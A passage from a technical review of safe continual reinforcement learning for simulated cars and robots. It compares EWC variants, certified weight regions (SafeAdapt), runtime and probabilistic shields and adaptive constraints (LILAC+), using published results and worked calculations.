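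The paper's other measure, the trajectory safety rate, is meant to be the share of episodes without an unsafe action. The formula instead averages $\phi(s)$ over the states the agent visits, which can give a very different number. With a 1% chance of error at each of 50 independent decisions, the average over states is 0.99, but the share of episodes without an error is about 0.61. For driving, counting whole episodes is safer.

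A developer could also use the old policy to find the cause of each violation on an old street. The simulator can return to the state just before the unsafe action, and the developer can check what the old policy would have done there. If it would have made the same choice in a state it often visited, EWC has probably preserved unsafe behaviour. If it would have chosen a safe action with high confidence, the small Fisher value is a likely cause. If the state is unlike any in the Fisher sample, the car has probably reached unfamiliar ground or a danger that was missing from the sample. PPO-EWC already stores the old weights, so this check needs no extra training.

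## Changing what the penalty protects

EWC protects whatever a policy does when training on a task ends. A developer can try to make that behaviour safer before EWC records it, or can give less importance to samples in which the agent broke a rule. Coursey and colleagues tried both methods on their damaged robots and robot arm. Both methods require someone to choose what to protect, and Wiest warns that a penalty based on the wrong choice can protect the wrong behaviour even if training minimises the penalty accurately.

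### Safe EWC

Safe EWC is PPO-EWC with a different reward. At every step it subtracts a multiple of the cost:

$$r_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \beta\, C(s,a), \qquad \beta = 5.$$

PPO computes its advantages from this lower reward, so the policy learns to avoid violations while it learns the task. EWC then stores the weights and Fisher values as usual, but they describe a safer policy. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the decay factor in online EWC.)

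On the legged robots, the cost is 1 for each step above the speed limit. HalfCheetah's reward is its forward speed minus a small amount for large torques, so running at the limit of 3.21 metres per second earns about 3.2 per step. Running at 5 metres per second earns about 0, because the penalty subtracts 5. Speeding would earn more than running at the limit only above about 8.2 metres per second, much faster than the robot ran without the penalty.

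Coursey and colleagues (2025) chose $\beta$ by dividing the highest reward that PPO-EWC achieved by the highest cost, to make cost as important as reward. They warned that a poorly chosen $\beta$ could make the agent ignore safety or optimize for little else, although they had not seen this happen on the legged robots.

The table compares PPO-EWC with both repairs in the 2026 study by Coursey and colleagues. The second repair, CF-EWC, changes the Fisher values. Each figure is a mean over five seeds and all tasks. Both repairs used the same network size and lambda as PPO-EWC.

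| Benchmark | Measure | PPO-EWC | Safe EWC | CF-EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Final reward | 2,037 | 1,631 | 2,067 |
| | Forgetting | 0.242 | 0.180 | 0.221 |
| | Total cost | 6,423 ± 3,476 | 393 ± 452 | 6,294 ± 3,417 |
| Ant | Final reward | 3,645 | 2,690 | 3,740 |
| | Forgetting | 0.008 | 0.051 | 0.006 |
| | Total cost | 11,062 ± 2,273 | 312 ± 66 | 11,209 ± 1,457 |
| Robot arm | Success | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
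| | Forgetting | 0.366 | 0.070 | 0.510 |
| | Total cost | 130,253 ± 207,225 | 25,014 ± 23,110 | 126,259 ± 251,985 |

Safe EWC cut the total cost by 94% on HalfCheetah and 97% on the Ant, but reduced the reward by 20% and 26% respectively. Some loss of reward was unavoidable because these robots are rewarded for running fast. On the Ant, Safe EWC's cost was also well below the 801 of the best constrained algorithm, CPPO-PID. That comparison slightly favours Safe EWC, because the constrained algorithms were trained only to keep the cost within a limit of 25, whereas Safe EWC penalised every violation.

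The arm did much worse, succeeding in only 14% of attempts, so its low forgetting score means little. $\beta$ was again 5, although the arm's cost is the mug's tilt in degrees. One degree of tilt loses as much reward as a speeding step, and a mug lying flat loses 450 per step. A mug that falls at step 100 of a 500-step episode and stays down loses 180,000 over the remaining steps. Under the 2025 rule, a $\beta$ of 5 would suit the arm only if its best episode earned about 225,000. The policy probably learned to keep away from the mug, which stands between the arm and its goal.

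A smaller $\beta$ might not be enough, because PPO-Lagrangian and CPPO-PID adjust the weight on cost automatically and still succeeded in only 12% and 1% of attempts. Safe EWC also wasn't consistently safer on the arm. On the button task it succeeded 39% of the time with a total cost of 42,172, while plain PPO succeeded every time with a cost of 4,296. The spreads are wide, but there is no sign that Safe EWC's lower success rate came with any gain in safety on this task.

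It is also unclear how much EWC contributed to the low costs on the legged robots, because neither paper tested plain PPO with the same reduced reward. The speed limit applied in every task, so the robots practised obeying it throughout training and may not have needed to remember it. The best evidence for retention comes from the 2025 study. On the intact HalfCheetah, Safe EWC had higher costs than CPO at first but lower costs by the fourth visit. Coursey and colleagues suggest that Safe EWC may help the agent remember the constraint. However, the agent had also trained for four million steps on damaged robots under the same speed limit before that visit, which could have produced the same improvement.

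### Cost-Fisher EWC

Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC) leaves the reward alone and discounts samples in which the agent incurred a cost:

$$F_j^{\text{CF}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{1+c_n}\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_{\theta^*}(a_n \mid s_n)}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2,$$

where $c_n$ is the cost of sample $n$. The idea is to hold the weights behind safe behaviour and let later training change the ones behind violations.

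| Cost of the sample | Example | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no violation | 1 |
| 1 | one step above the speed limit | 0.5 |
| 9 | mug tilted by 9° | 0.1 |
| 90 | mug lying flat | 0.011 |

CF-EWC's total costs were within about 3% of PPO-EWC's on all three benchmarks. (The pseudocode in the appendix still subtracts cost from the reward, but the main text says that CF-EWC does not, and costs this high fit the main text.)

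For the legged robots, the formula is unlikely to give a very different result from ordinary EWC. Their cost at any step is 0 or 1, so no weight can lose more than half its importance. If a robot broke the speed limit throughout the sampled episode, every Fisher value would halve, which is the same as using ordinary EWC with half the lambda. If a policy has no violations, $c_n = 0$ in every sample and the formula reduces to ordinary EWC. CF-EWC therefore gives no extra protection to a car that finished its first street without breaking a rule, which is the case Gaurav most wanted to protect.

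Even a large discount would not by itself make the policy safer, because it only weakens the pull towards the old weight and doesn't move the weight towards a better value. Suppose $\lambda = 10$, a weight has a Fisher value of 0.1, and the new task pushes it with a constant gradient of 0.5. With the penalty multiplied by $\lambda/2$, as in both papers, the weight stops 0.5 away from its old value. Halving the Fisher value lets it move 1.0 away, in whichever direction the new task pushes. If the reward favours speed, this may well lead to more speeding.

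The discount can also weaken safe behaviour, because Fisher information measures how sensitive all the action probabilities are to the policy's parameters, not how much the agent should repeat a sampled action. For the policy that brakes near a parked car with probability 0.99, most of the Fisher value of 0.0099 comes from the rare samples in which the car drives on. If driving on has a cost of 1, CF-EWC lowers the value to 0.0050. If the cost is 9, the value falls to 0.0011, and the decision to brake loses most of its protection.

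Wiest measured a related imbalance in a small classifier with two inputs. When 5% of the training labels were wrong, the mislabelled samples accounted for 78% of the total importance under the empirical Fisher calculation, but only about 5% under Wiest's normalised version. That was supervised learning, but a few surprising samples can also dominate the importance values for a policy. In that case the surprising samples are improbable actions, which can be mistakes or ordinary exploration.

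Timing is another difficulty in driving. If a car swerves too late, the collision comes several steps later, and only the sample at the moment of impact has a cost, so the samples that include the late swerve keep their full importance. A developer could replace $c_n$ with the total cost over the next few seconds, but this would also reduce the importance of good decisions that happened to precede a crash.

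On the robot arm, the factor can fall far below one half. Coursey and colleagues computed the Fisher values from the final episode on each task, so if the mug lay flat for most of that episode, the task would lose nearly all its protection. This might be why CF-EWC forgot more than PPO-EWC (0.510 against 0.366), but five seeds are too few to be confident. On the legged robots, CF-EWC forgot slightly less than PPO-EWC, which Coursey and colleagues attribute to greater plasticity.

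### Moving the cost into the loss

To test whether the cost belonged in the reward, Coursey and colleagues also added $\beta \times \text{cost}$ directly to PPO-EWC's loss on HalfCheetah, again with $\beta = 5$. The total cost was 6,422.6, compared with 393.1 when the penalty was in the reward. They suggest the cost term was too weak relative to PPO's objective and the EWC penalty.

The published figures suggest instead that the term added in the loss version has no gradient. That version's row matches PPO-EWC's in every printed digit, including the reward of 2,036.6 and the spreads of both reward and cost. Even a weak extra gradient would normally change the robot's movements slightly, and the runs would then diverge.

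A recorded cost is such a term. Once the robot has driven or run through a batch of $N$ steps, the costs are fixed numbers, and so is their average:

$$\nabla_\theta \left(\beta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} C_t\right) = 0.$$

If 200 of 1,000 steps break the speed limit, the loss rises by $5 \times 0.2 = 1$ for every setting of the weights, so the gradient and the resulting update stay the same. To reduce violations, the loss has to connect the cost to the probabilities of the actions that led to it. A policy-gradient method can do this with a cost advantage $A^C_t$, which measures how much more cost an action led to than the policy's average behaviour. The method replaces the advantage $A_t$ in its usual update with $A^C_t$ and makes actions with a positive $A^C_t$ less likely.

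The paper describes the loss penalty only as $\beta \times \text{Cost}$ and does not specify whether the penalty used cost advantages. A constant term would fit both that description and the results, but a copying error in the table could also explain the results. Either way, the ablation does not show that a cost penalty works better in the reward than in a properly built loss.

The two versions should be very similar. Advantage estimates are sums of rewards and value estimates, so subtracting five times the cost from the reward gives an advantage of about $A_t - 5A^C_t$. PPO-Lagrangian uses the same combination, but its multiplier changes during training. Safe EWC is therefore close to PPO-Lagrangian with the multiplier fixed at 5 and an EWC penalty added, apart from details such as how each version clips its updates.

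### Protecting behaviour on safe frames

*Act on What You See* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) combined selective protection with training that does push towards safe actions. The study adapted a vision-language-action model for robot navigation, a network that turns camera images and a goal into robot movements. It used supervised learning on recorded pavement journeys, not reinforcement learning.

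The first stage taught the model to leave more room for people than for objects. Wang and colleagues used image-editing software to replace pedestrians with items such as bins and traffic cones, which produced about 26,700 pairs of scenes with the same layout. The second stage taught the model to react before a collision, using the smallest distance to an obstacle over the next second or so:

| Smallest distance | What the model learns to do |
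|---|---|
| above 0.3 m | follow the path the human operator took |
| 0.15 to 0.3 m | steer towards the clearest path at 30% of its length |
| below 0.15 m | stop |

The second stage uses EWC to preserve the social behaviour from the first, with Fisher values computed only on safe frames. This goes further than CF-EWC because unsafe frames contribute nothing to a weight's importance. The second stage also has targets that specify what the model should do in dangerous frames, which CF-EWC lacks.

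Wang and colleagues then added their protective measures one at a time. Across 4,902 test frames, they counted a frame as a near-collision if the model's predicted path passed within 0.6 metres of an obstacle. They measured social accuracy on the matched scenes with people and objects.

| Protection during the second stage | Near-collisions | Social accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,593 | 74% |
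| EWC on safe frames | 671 | 87% |
| and a frozen middle-layer connection | 374 | 84% |
| and a second EWC penalty for the person-object scenes | 334 | 93% |

The original model had 2,460 near-collisions and a social accuracy of 53%, which the first stage raised to 96%. Without protection, the second stage lowered that accuracy by 22 points, and safe-frame EWC prevented 13 points of that loss. This is the clearest evidence here that EWC can preserve a chosen kind of behaviour through later safety training, although Wang and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between training runs.

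EWC also reduced near-collisions, which is more surprising because a penalty on changing weights would normally slow new learning. Part of the reason is that unprotected training introduced near-collisions in 25.2% of previously safe frames (about 615), compared with 3.6% (about 88) for the complete method. These new near-collisions are the navigation equivalent of negative flips. Wang and colleagues label the 25.2% result "w/o EWC", but its total of 1,590 near-collisions almost matches that of the version with no protection, so freezing probably accounts for some of the difference.

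EWC was not essential for avoiding obstacles. A simpler version, with neither EWC nor the added middle-layer connection, had only 326 near-collisions, but its social accuracy was 41%, worse than the original model's. All these tests compared predicted paths with recorded laser scans, so they did not test how the model handled the results of its own movements. Wang and colleagues also ran the complete method on a four-legged robot in a narrow corridor. It had no collisions in 18 trials, while the original model collided in 31% of 13 trials. Those trials did not include a version without EWC.

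### Safe EWC on streets with a collision penalty

On Gaurav's streets, the reward already subtracts 100 for a collision. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, Safe EWC with $\beta = 5$ would only raise the penalty from 100 to 105.

Consider a car that has to choose between stopping behind a parked vehicle and trying to pass it, with a probability $q$ of hitting it. Stopping gives −100 and reaching the goal gives 250. Ignoring the small penalty for each time step, trying to pass has the higher expected reward when

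$$250(1-q) - (100+\beta)\,q > -100, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < \frac{350}{350+\beta}.$$

| $\beta$ | Reward for a collision | Collision risk above which stopping pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | 100% |
| 5 | −105 | 98.6% |
| 250 | −350 | 58% |
| 34,650 | −34,750 | 1% |

With Gaurav's reward, attempting the pass has a higher expected return than stopping unless a collision is certain. The 2025 rule for choosing $\beta$ would give at most 250 here, and the car would still attempt passes with a collision risk of more than one in two. Raising $\beta$ to 34,650 would lower the highest risk it accepts to 1%, but such a large, rare penalty would make PPO's advantage estimates very noisy. Removing the penalty for stopping would help a little, since stopping would then have the higher expected return at any collision risk above 71%, even with $\beta = 0$.

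A cost for driving too close would help more than a cost for collisions alone. Suppose each step within a metre of a parked car has a cost of 1. With $\beta = 5$, a close pass that lasts ten steps loses 50, while a wider path that takes five extra steps loses only 5. The car gets this signal on ordinary drives, long before it crashes, and EWC would then record a policy that prefers the wider path. Gaurav collects successful drives throughout training, so the Fisher sample would include early close passes unless the developer excluded them. CF-EWC could use the new cost to discount those passes. With a cost for collisions alone, it would change nothing, because every drive in the sample would have a cost of zero.

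A stronger penalty can also make the old behaviour easier to overwrite, because EWC protects confident decisions poorly. In the earlier braking example, raising the probability of braking from 0.90 to 0.99 reduced the push needed to reverse the decision from 2.0 to 0.45. The car would be safer when it finished training on the first street, but training on the next street could more easily undo its braking behaviour.

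Whether that matters depends on the later streets. All four of Gaurav's streets have parked cars, so the collision penalty would keep training the car to avoid them, with or without EWC. On streets without junctions, the car would get no such practice at following a rule about stopping at them. To find out what EWC adds to the reduced reward, a developer could put a junction on the first street only, train PPO and PPO-EWC with the same cost penalty, and count unlawful junction entries on that street after each later stage, with learning switched off.

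## Hard limits: certified weight regions and runtime shields

EWC discourages changes to a policy but does not rule any out. Some newer methods set hard limits instead. One method keeps later training inside a certified weight region, a set of weights for which the policy is proven to make safe choices on the old task. Another uses a runtime shield, which does not limit the weights but blocks unsafe actions while the agent drives. In reinforcement learning, the evidence for certified regions comes from small grid worlds, while researchers have also tested shields in simple driving simulators.

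### SafeAdapt step by step

SafeAdapt, which Anisimov and colleagues published in April 2026, protects an agent's safety on one task while PPO trains it on another:

1. Label every unsafe state-action pair on the old task. A pair is unsafe if the action has any chance of taking the agent straight into an unsafe state, such as a hole in the ice.
2. List the safety-critical states and the safe actions in each.
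3. Train a policy on the old task, then fine-tune it until its most probable action is safe in every critical state.
4. Find the largest box of weights around that policy in which a safe action provably always comes out on top.
5. Train on the new task with PPO, and clip every weight back into the box after each gradient step.

The labels need only a simple rule, such as "moving towards an adjacent hole is unsafe", not a full model of the environment.

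Each weight $j$ has its own half-width $h_j$ and must stay between $\theta^*_j - h_j$ and $\theta^*_j + h_j$. SafeAdapt looks for the box with the largest volume by maximising $\sum_j \log h_j$. The search method comes from *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm et al., 2025), which explains that computing the exact largest safe region is intractable but that simple shapes such as boxes are manageable.

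The proof uses interval bound propagation, which treats each weight as a range and computes the lowest and highest values that each neuron and action score could take. In a simple example, the score for braking near a parked car is a single weight, now 3, and the score for driving on is another, now 1. If the weights can each move by up to 0.9, the braking score cannot fall below 2.1 and the other cannot rise above 1.9, so the car brakes for any weights within these ranges. If PPO pushes the second weight to 2.4, clipping returns it to 1.9, regardless of how much reward driving on earns in the new street.

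The bounds become looser in deeper networks. If both scores depend on the same hidden neuron, the calculation may use the neuron's lowest value in one score and its highest in the other, although the neuron can't have both at once. The proof is still valid, but the box is smaller than necessary.

Certified weight regions avoid EWC's weak protection of rare dangers and confident choices. The proof must hold even in the worst critical state, however rarely the agent meets it, and a confident safe choice leaves a larger margin before the policy prefers another action.

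### Why the probability threshold works

The most probable action can switch abruptly as the weights change, which makes it hard to use in a gradient-based search. SafeAdapt therefore uses the total probability of the safe actions, which changes smoothly. If a state has $k$ safe actions and their total probability is above $k/(k+1)$, the top action must be safe:

- The average probability of the safe actions is above $\frac{1}{k+1}$, so the most probable safe action is above $\frac{1}{k+1}$ too.
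- The unsafe actions together have less than $1 - \frac{k}{k+1} = \frac{1}{k+1}$, so each of them is below $\frac{1}{k+1}$.

If three of four actions are safe, for example, their total probability must exceed 0.75. At least one safe action then has a probability above 0.25, and the unsafe action has less than 0.25. SafeAdapt uses the strictest threshold, set by the critical state with the most safe actions, for all critical states. With Gaurav's 13 driving commands, that threshold could be as high as 12/13, or about 0.92.

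A policy can be safe without meeting the threshold. Anisimov and colleagues give the example of one safe action with a probability of 0.25 and four unsafe ones with 0.1875 each. The most probable action is safe, but the total probability of safe actions is well below the required 0.5. Dividing the network's scores by a temperature below 1 before calculating the probabilities widens the gaps between the scores without changing their order. At a temperature of 0.2, the safe action's probability rises to 0.51 and the policy meets the threshold.

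Below the threshold, the total probability of the safe actions is a poor guide to whether the agent will choose one of them. If two safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and an unsafe one has 0.40, the agent chooses a safe action. If those probabilities change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the unsafe action becomes the most probable. Rewarding only a higher safe total could therefore make the policy less safe.

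### Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt in two small grid worlds with four movement commands. In Frozen Lake, the agent must cross a 4×4 lake without falling into a hole. The holes are in different places in the second task, and one of the network's inputs identifies the task. In Poisoned Apple, the agent collects safe apples on a 5×5 grid and must avoid poisoned ones. The apples' positions change between tasks, and no input identifies the task. The table gives averages over ten seeds after training on the second task.

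| Test | Method | Critical states safe on old task | Trajectories safe on old task | Old-task reward | New-task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Plain PPO | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | PPO with EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | Plain PPO | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| | PPO with EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

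On Frozen Lake, EWC kept 94% of the critical states safe but only 60% of the trajectories. A few unsafe choices are enough to make a trajectory unsafe if they lie on the agent's route. The published spread of 0.49 matches ten runs in which six scored 1 and four scored 0, so six of the ten policies were probably safe and the other four led the agent into a hole.

In Poisoned Apple, plain PPO and EWC both forgot the safe action in about 7% of critical states, yet every trajectory stayed safe because the agent's usual route avoided those states. Ordinary test drives would miss this kind of forgetting, which might appear only when a gust of wind or a slightly different starting position took the car off its usual path.

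SafeAdapt preserved safety better than performance on the old task. In Poisoned Apple, the policy's reward on that task fell from 1.96 to 0.91 after it trained on the second task, the same final reward as plain PPO. The box guarantees that the agent avoids poisoned apples, but not that it still collects the safe ones.

The comparison with EWC is less complete than the one with plain PPO. Anisimov and colleagues report only one value of lambda, 5,000, so another setting might have retained more. Their fine-tuning in step 3 may also have made the old policy very confident in its safe choices, which would have weakened EWC's protection.

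They then tried larger lakes, with holes in a different pattern:

| Lake | EWC: critical states safe | EWC: trajectories safe | SafeAdapt: trajectories safe | SafeAdapt: new-task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 67% | 30% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 6×6 | 74% | 10% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 8×8 | 79% | 12% | 100% | 0.88 |

EWC kept a larger share of critical states safe on the bigger lakes, but fewer of its trajectories. Longer routes probably explain this, since they give the agent more chances to meet a state where it has forgotten the safe action. SafeAdapt began to lose some ability to learn on the largest lake, where EWC still earned 1.00 on the new task. (The 8×8 figures look like averages over eight runs and not the stated ten, because 0.88 is seven successes out of eight.)

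### What the guarantee assumes

The proof covers a finite list of states, each with at least one safe action. The policy must be safe before training on the new task begins, or no box can be built. It must also always take its most probable action, because a policy that samples its actions could choose an unsafe one even inside the box.

The box may not contain a policy that can do the new task. If passing three parked cars required a weight to move by 2 and the box allowed 0.9, PPO could move the weight only to the edge of the box, and the agent would not learn to pass them. The certificate also doesn't cover safety on the new task, so the agent has to learn to be safe there in the usual way.

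Both tests stopped after two tasks. To train on a third, a developer would need a new box, inside the first, in which the policy is provably safe on both earlier tasks. Each further task would leave the weights the same room to change or less, and eventually there could be none. EWC has a similar difficulty when its penalties accumulate, but it can always give up some old behaviour to learn something new, which SafeAdapt does not allow.

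### What driving adds

A car's position, speed and heading are continuous, so nobody can list every critical state. A developer could divide them into a grid instead. On a street 100 metres long and 7 metres wide, 10-centimetre squares give 70,000 positions. With 20 headings and 30 speeds, that makes 42 million states for a single arrangement of parked cars, and the proof would still not cover the states in between. Interval bounds can cover ranges of inputs as well as weights, so a developer could in principle certify whole grid cells, but the extra uncertainty would loosen the bounds and shrink the certified weight region.

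Rules with memory enlarge the list further, because the labels have to cover each combination of the car's state and the rule's automaton state.

The hardest part is that braking must begin several steps before a collision, but SafeAdapt's label covers only the next step. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 2.5 seconds and 18.75 metres to stop. If it chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, the label marks driving on as unsafe only when a parked car is within 1.5 metres, which is too late for braking to prevent the collision.

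A useful label would mark an action as unsafe if the car could no longer stop in time after taking it. Driving on for one more step takes the car 1.5 metres closer, and it then needs 18.75 metres to stop, so driving on is unsafe at any distance below 20.25 metres. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving labels from a shield in future work, which could add rules that span several steps.

SafeAdapt's definition of "unsafe" is also very strict for traffic, because it rules out any action with even a small chance of leading to an unsafe state. Another driver could swerve at any moment, so on a busy road every action might count as unsafe, and the proof would have no safe actions left. A developer would have to accept a small risk or limit what other drivers can do in the model.

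### Shields and the models behind them

A shield gives the agent a set of allowed actions in each state. In the definition used by *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent must always take an action from that set, and the shield must not change the policy's choice if it is allowed. The definition does not refer to the network's weights, so even if later training has erased the car's habit of braking, the shield still blocks the command to drive on when that action is not allowed.

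A conventional shield needs a model of the environment to decide which actions to allow. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates this model from a grid world, calculates the risk of every state-action pair, and masks the actions whose risk is too high. In a test where the agent has to avoid lava, the risk thresholds were 1% and 0.1%. The calculation covers the agent's whole future, not just the next step, so an equivalent shield for a car could require braking at 20 metres.

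If its model is wrong, the shield can allow a crash even if the network has forgotten nothing and the shield works as designed. Suppose the car from the earlier example trains next on a wet street, where it can brake at only 3 metres per second squared. It now needs 37.5 metres to stop, but a shield built for dry roads lets it drive on until about 20 metres remain.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) tested a shield that rejected unsafe actions in a simulated car race, where driving onto the grass was a violation. The shield led to 18% more violations than plain PPO, even with perfect sensors. The sensors detected nearby grass but did not account for the car's inertia, so the shield could accept a command that took the car off the track a moment later.

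A shield can learn its model from new data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* takes this approach and reports a trade-off between safety and exploration. The agent has to try a blocked action to find out whether it has become safe.

### How a shield can hide forgetting

Anisimov and colleagues object that, with a shield in place, a policy that has forgotten how to brake can have the same collision record as one that still brakes correctly. A drone experiment shows how much a policy's commands can differ from the shielded ones. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) added a filter that replaces an unsafe acceleration with a nearby safe one, then updated a partly trained network while a simulated drone flew through unfamiliar mazes. About two thirds of the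 network's commands broke the safety constraint, but every command that reached the drone satisfied it. Without the filter, the drone hit a wall in nearly every flight.

With an untrained network, the filter kept the drone from touching any walls, but the drone never reached its goal. Adding the filter only after training could also make the drone reach its goal less often. With the smallest training set, it did so in 60 of 108 flights, compared with 102 when the network had trained with the filter. With more data, adding the filter after training worked slightly better, so these results do not settle when to add one.

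A developer can detect hidden forgetting by counting how often the shield intervenes. *EvoPlan* (2026), which puts a rule-based shield around a driving model, reports the number of replaced commands alongside collisions and red-light violations. A clear rise in that number on an old street after later training would suggest that the policy had lost some safe behaviour, provided the shield and the starting positions stayed the same. The number is not a count of near-collisions, because a shield can also replace harmless commands. Findeisen and colleagues point out that their filter is cautious and sometimes does this.

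Shield interventions can also fail to reveal forgetting in states that the shielded car no longer reaches. A better test would also run the policy in simulation with the shield off and check its choices in a fixed set of critical states.

### Probabilistic logic shields

Ordinary shields treat an action as either safe or unsafe, but a camera may be only 80% sure that there is an obstacle ahead. The shield of Yang and colleagues uses such probabilities directly. A short logic program states the safety rules and calculates $P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ is safe in state $s$. The shield then adjusts the policy's action probabilities:

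$$\pi^{+}(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} P(\text{safe} \mid s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

In the paper's example, the policy accelerates with probability 0.5. There is an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards one causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28$. Assuming every other action is completely safe, the shielded probability of accelerating is $0.14/0.64$, or about 0.22.

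This is a softer limit than an ordinary shield, and forgetting can weaken it. If later training raised the policy's own probability of accelerating to 0.99, the shielded probability would be about 0.97. The shield removes an action completely only when the action has zero probability of being safe. A developer who wants protection that does not depend on the policy's weights would have to add a cut-off, such as blocking any action whose probability of being safe is below 99%.

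Probabilistic shields have an advantage during training. With a shield that rejects actions, PPO may update the policy as though it had chosen the accepted actions without the shield's help. Yang and colleagues calculate the gradient through the shielded policy, so the update accounts for the shield's effect. To push the network itself towards safer choices, they also add a safety loss, $-\log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe} \mid s)$, where $P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe} \mid s)$ is the chance that the shielded policy takes a safe action. This loss is zero where every action is safe, just as the cost of a junction rule is zero on streets without junctions, so it would not preserve what the network learned about an earlier danger.

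They compared the method with plain PPO and a rejecting shield in two grid games and the car race, using five seeds. With perfect sensors, it had 50.2% fewer violations than PPO and 25.7% fewer than the rejecting shield. With noisy sensors, the reductions were 51.3% and 24.5%. Rewards were slightly higher than with either alternative. The agents trained on one task at a time, so the experiments measured safety during learning but did not test retention.

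Looking further ahead reduced violations but soon became too slow:

| Steps ahead | Violations (normalised) | Evaluation time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 4 | not reported | 27.39 |

The braking car in the earlier example needs 25 steps to stop. At this rate of growth, the logic program could not compute that many steps ahead while the car was moving.

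### Shielding whole manoeuvres

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to address this problem. In one example, a car accelerates towards a green light. The action is safe at that moment, but it may leave too little room to stop when the light turns red. The shield therefore evaluates options, which are behaviours that last for several steps, such as driving to the next junction.

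An option $o$ is safe only if all its steps are safe:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(\text{safe} \mid s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps before the option ends, and the average covers the different ways in which it could unfold. Ten steps that are each 99% safe give a total of about 90%. The formula assumes that, once we know the states and actions, the safety of one step is independent of the safety of the others.

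The agent learns this probability without a full model of the environment. Suppose that an option has just taken the agent from state $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$. A second network, the safety critic, moves its estimate for $s$ towards

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\big[\beta(s') + (1-\beta(s'))\,\hat P(\text{safe} \mid s',o)\big].$$

Here $\beta(s')$ is the chance that the option ends on reaching $s'$, and $\hat P$ is the critic's current estimate. If the option ends, the target includes only the safety of the step just taken. Otherwise it also includes the estimated safety of the remaining steps. The shield uses the critic's estimates to adjust option probabilities in the same way the original method adjusts action probabilities.

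Ascari and colleagues tested this with ten seeds in LogiCity, a simplified city on a grid. In half the episodes it is school time and pedestrians stand on the shortest route, so the agent has to go another way. On one map, the simulator forces the agent to repeat its previous move 30% of the time to imitate inertia, so a last-moment turn away from the pedestrians can fail.

On that map, option shielding had 98% fewer violations than one-step shielding when the critic was trained beforehand, and 75% fewer when it learned alongside the policy. All the methods learned to reach the goal almost optimally. The agents with option shielding made fewer decisions, each covering more steps, which could explain part of the reduction. An agent that used the same options with a Lagrange multiplier instead of a shield is a fairer comparison, and option shielding had 99% and 80% fewer violations than that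 agent, respectively.

On a larger map, the one-step shield also had few violations, but its agent never learned to reach the goal. Option shielding solved the task with almost no violations when the critic was trained beforehand. When the critic learned during the agent's training, option shielding had 83% fewer violations than the agent with the Lagrange multiplier.

An option's safety depends on the option and the environment, not on the policy that chooses between options. If later training changed only that policy, the old safety estimates would still be correct on the old street. But the critic in these tests was usually a neural network, and further training on new streets could erase what it had learned about dangers on the old ones. To prevent this, a developer would have to freeze the critic, store old experience or protect the critic in some other way.

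In the tests, the agent also had ready-made options, correct rules and noise-free sensors. Ascari and colleagues list testing in the more realistic CARLA simulator as a next step.

### LILAC+: constraints that follow the traffic

The right safety margin can change even when the rule is correct. A two-second gap may be enough in calm traffic but too short among aggressive drivers. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes a safety layer, LILAC+, that adjusts its limits to current and predicted traffic.

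LILAC+ describes the traffic by its density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the amount of sensor noise. It predicts how these will change from the changes it has already observed, and uses the forecast in three constraints:

- **Context-based constraints** set limits such as the smallest gap in front, the time to a collision and the closing speed. The limits become stricter when the forecast is for denser or more aggressive traffic.
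- **Adaptation-speed constraints** compare how fast the traffic is likely to change with how fast the agent can adapt safely. The estimate of the agent's ability comes from the largest recent change after which it returned to allowed actions without an emergency fallback. If the traffic is likely to change faster than that, the limits tighten.
- **Soft-to-hard constraints** turn a budget for total safety cost into a limit for the next step.

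For the last of these, let $B$ be the remaining budget, $N$ the number of steps left, $R$ the predicted risk and $\rho$ the required speed of adaptation divided by the available speed. The limit for the next step is

$$\tau = \frac{B}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + aR + b\max(0,\rho-1)},$$

where $a$ and $b$ set the strength of the two adjustments. With a budget of 10 and 100 steps left, the basic limit is 0.1. If the two adjustments add up to 1, it falls to 0.05. An action has to satisfy all three constraints, and otherwise the layer replaces it with an allowed action or a cautious fallback. The same constraints can also add a penalty to the training objective.

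Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ on a simulated car merging onto a motorway under strongly changing traffic. The table gives averages over 30 runs from ten seeds.

| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety constraints | 165.10 ± 15.05 | 177.56 ± 8.87 |
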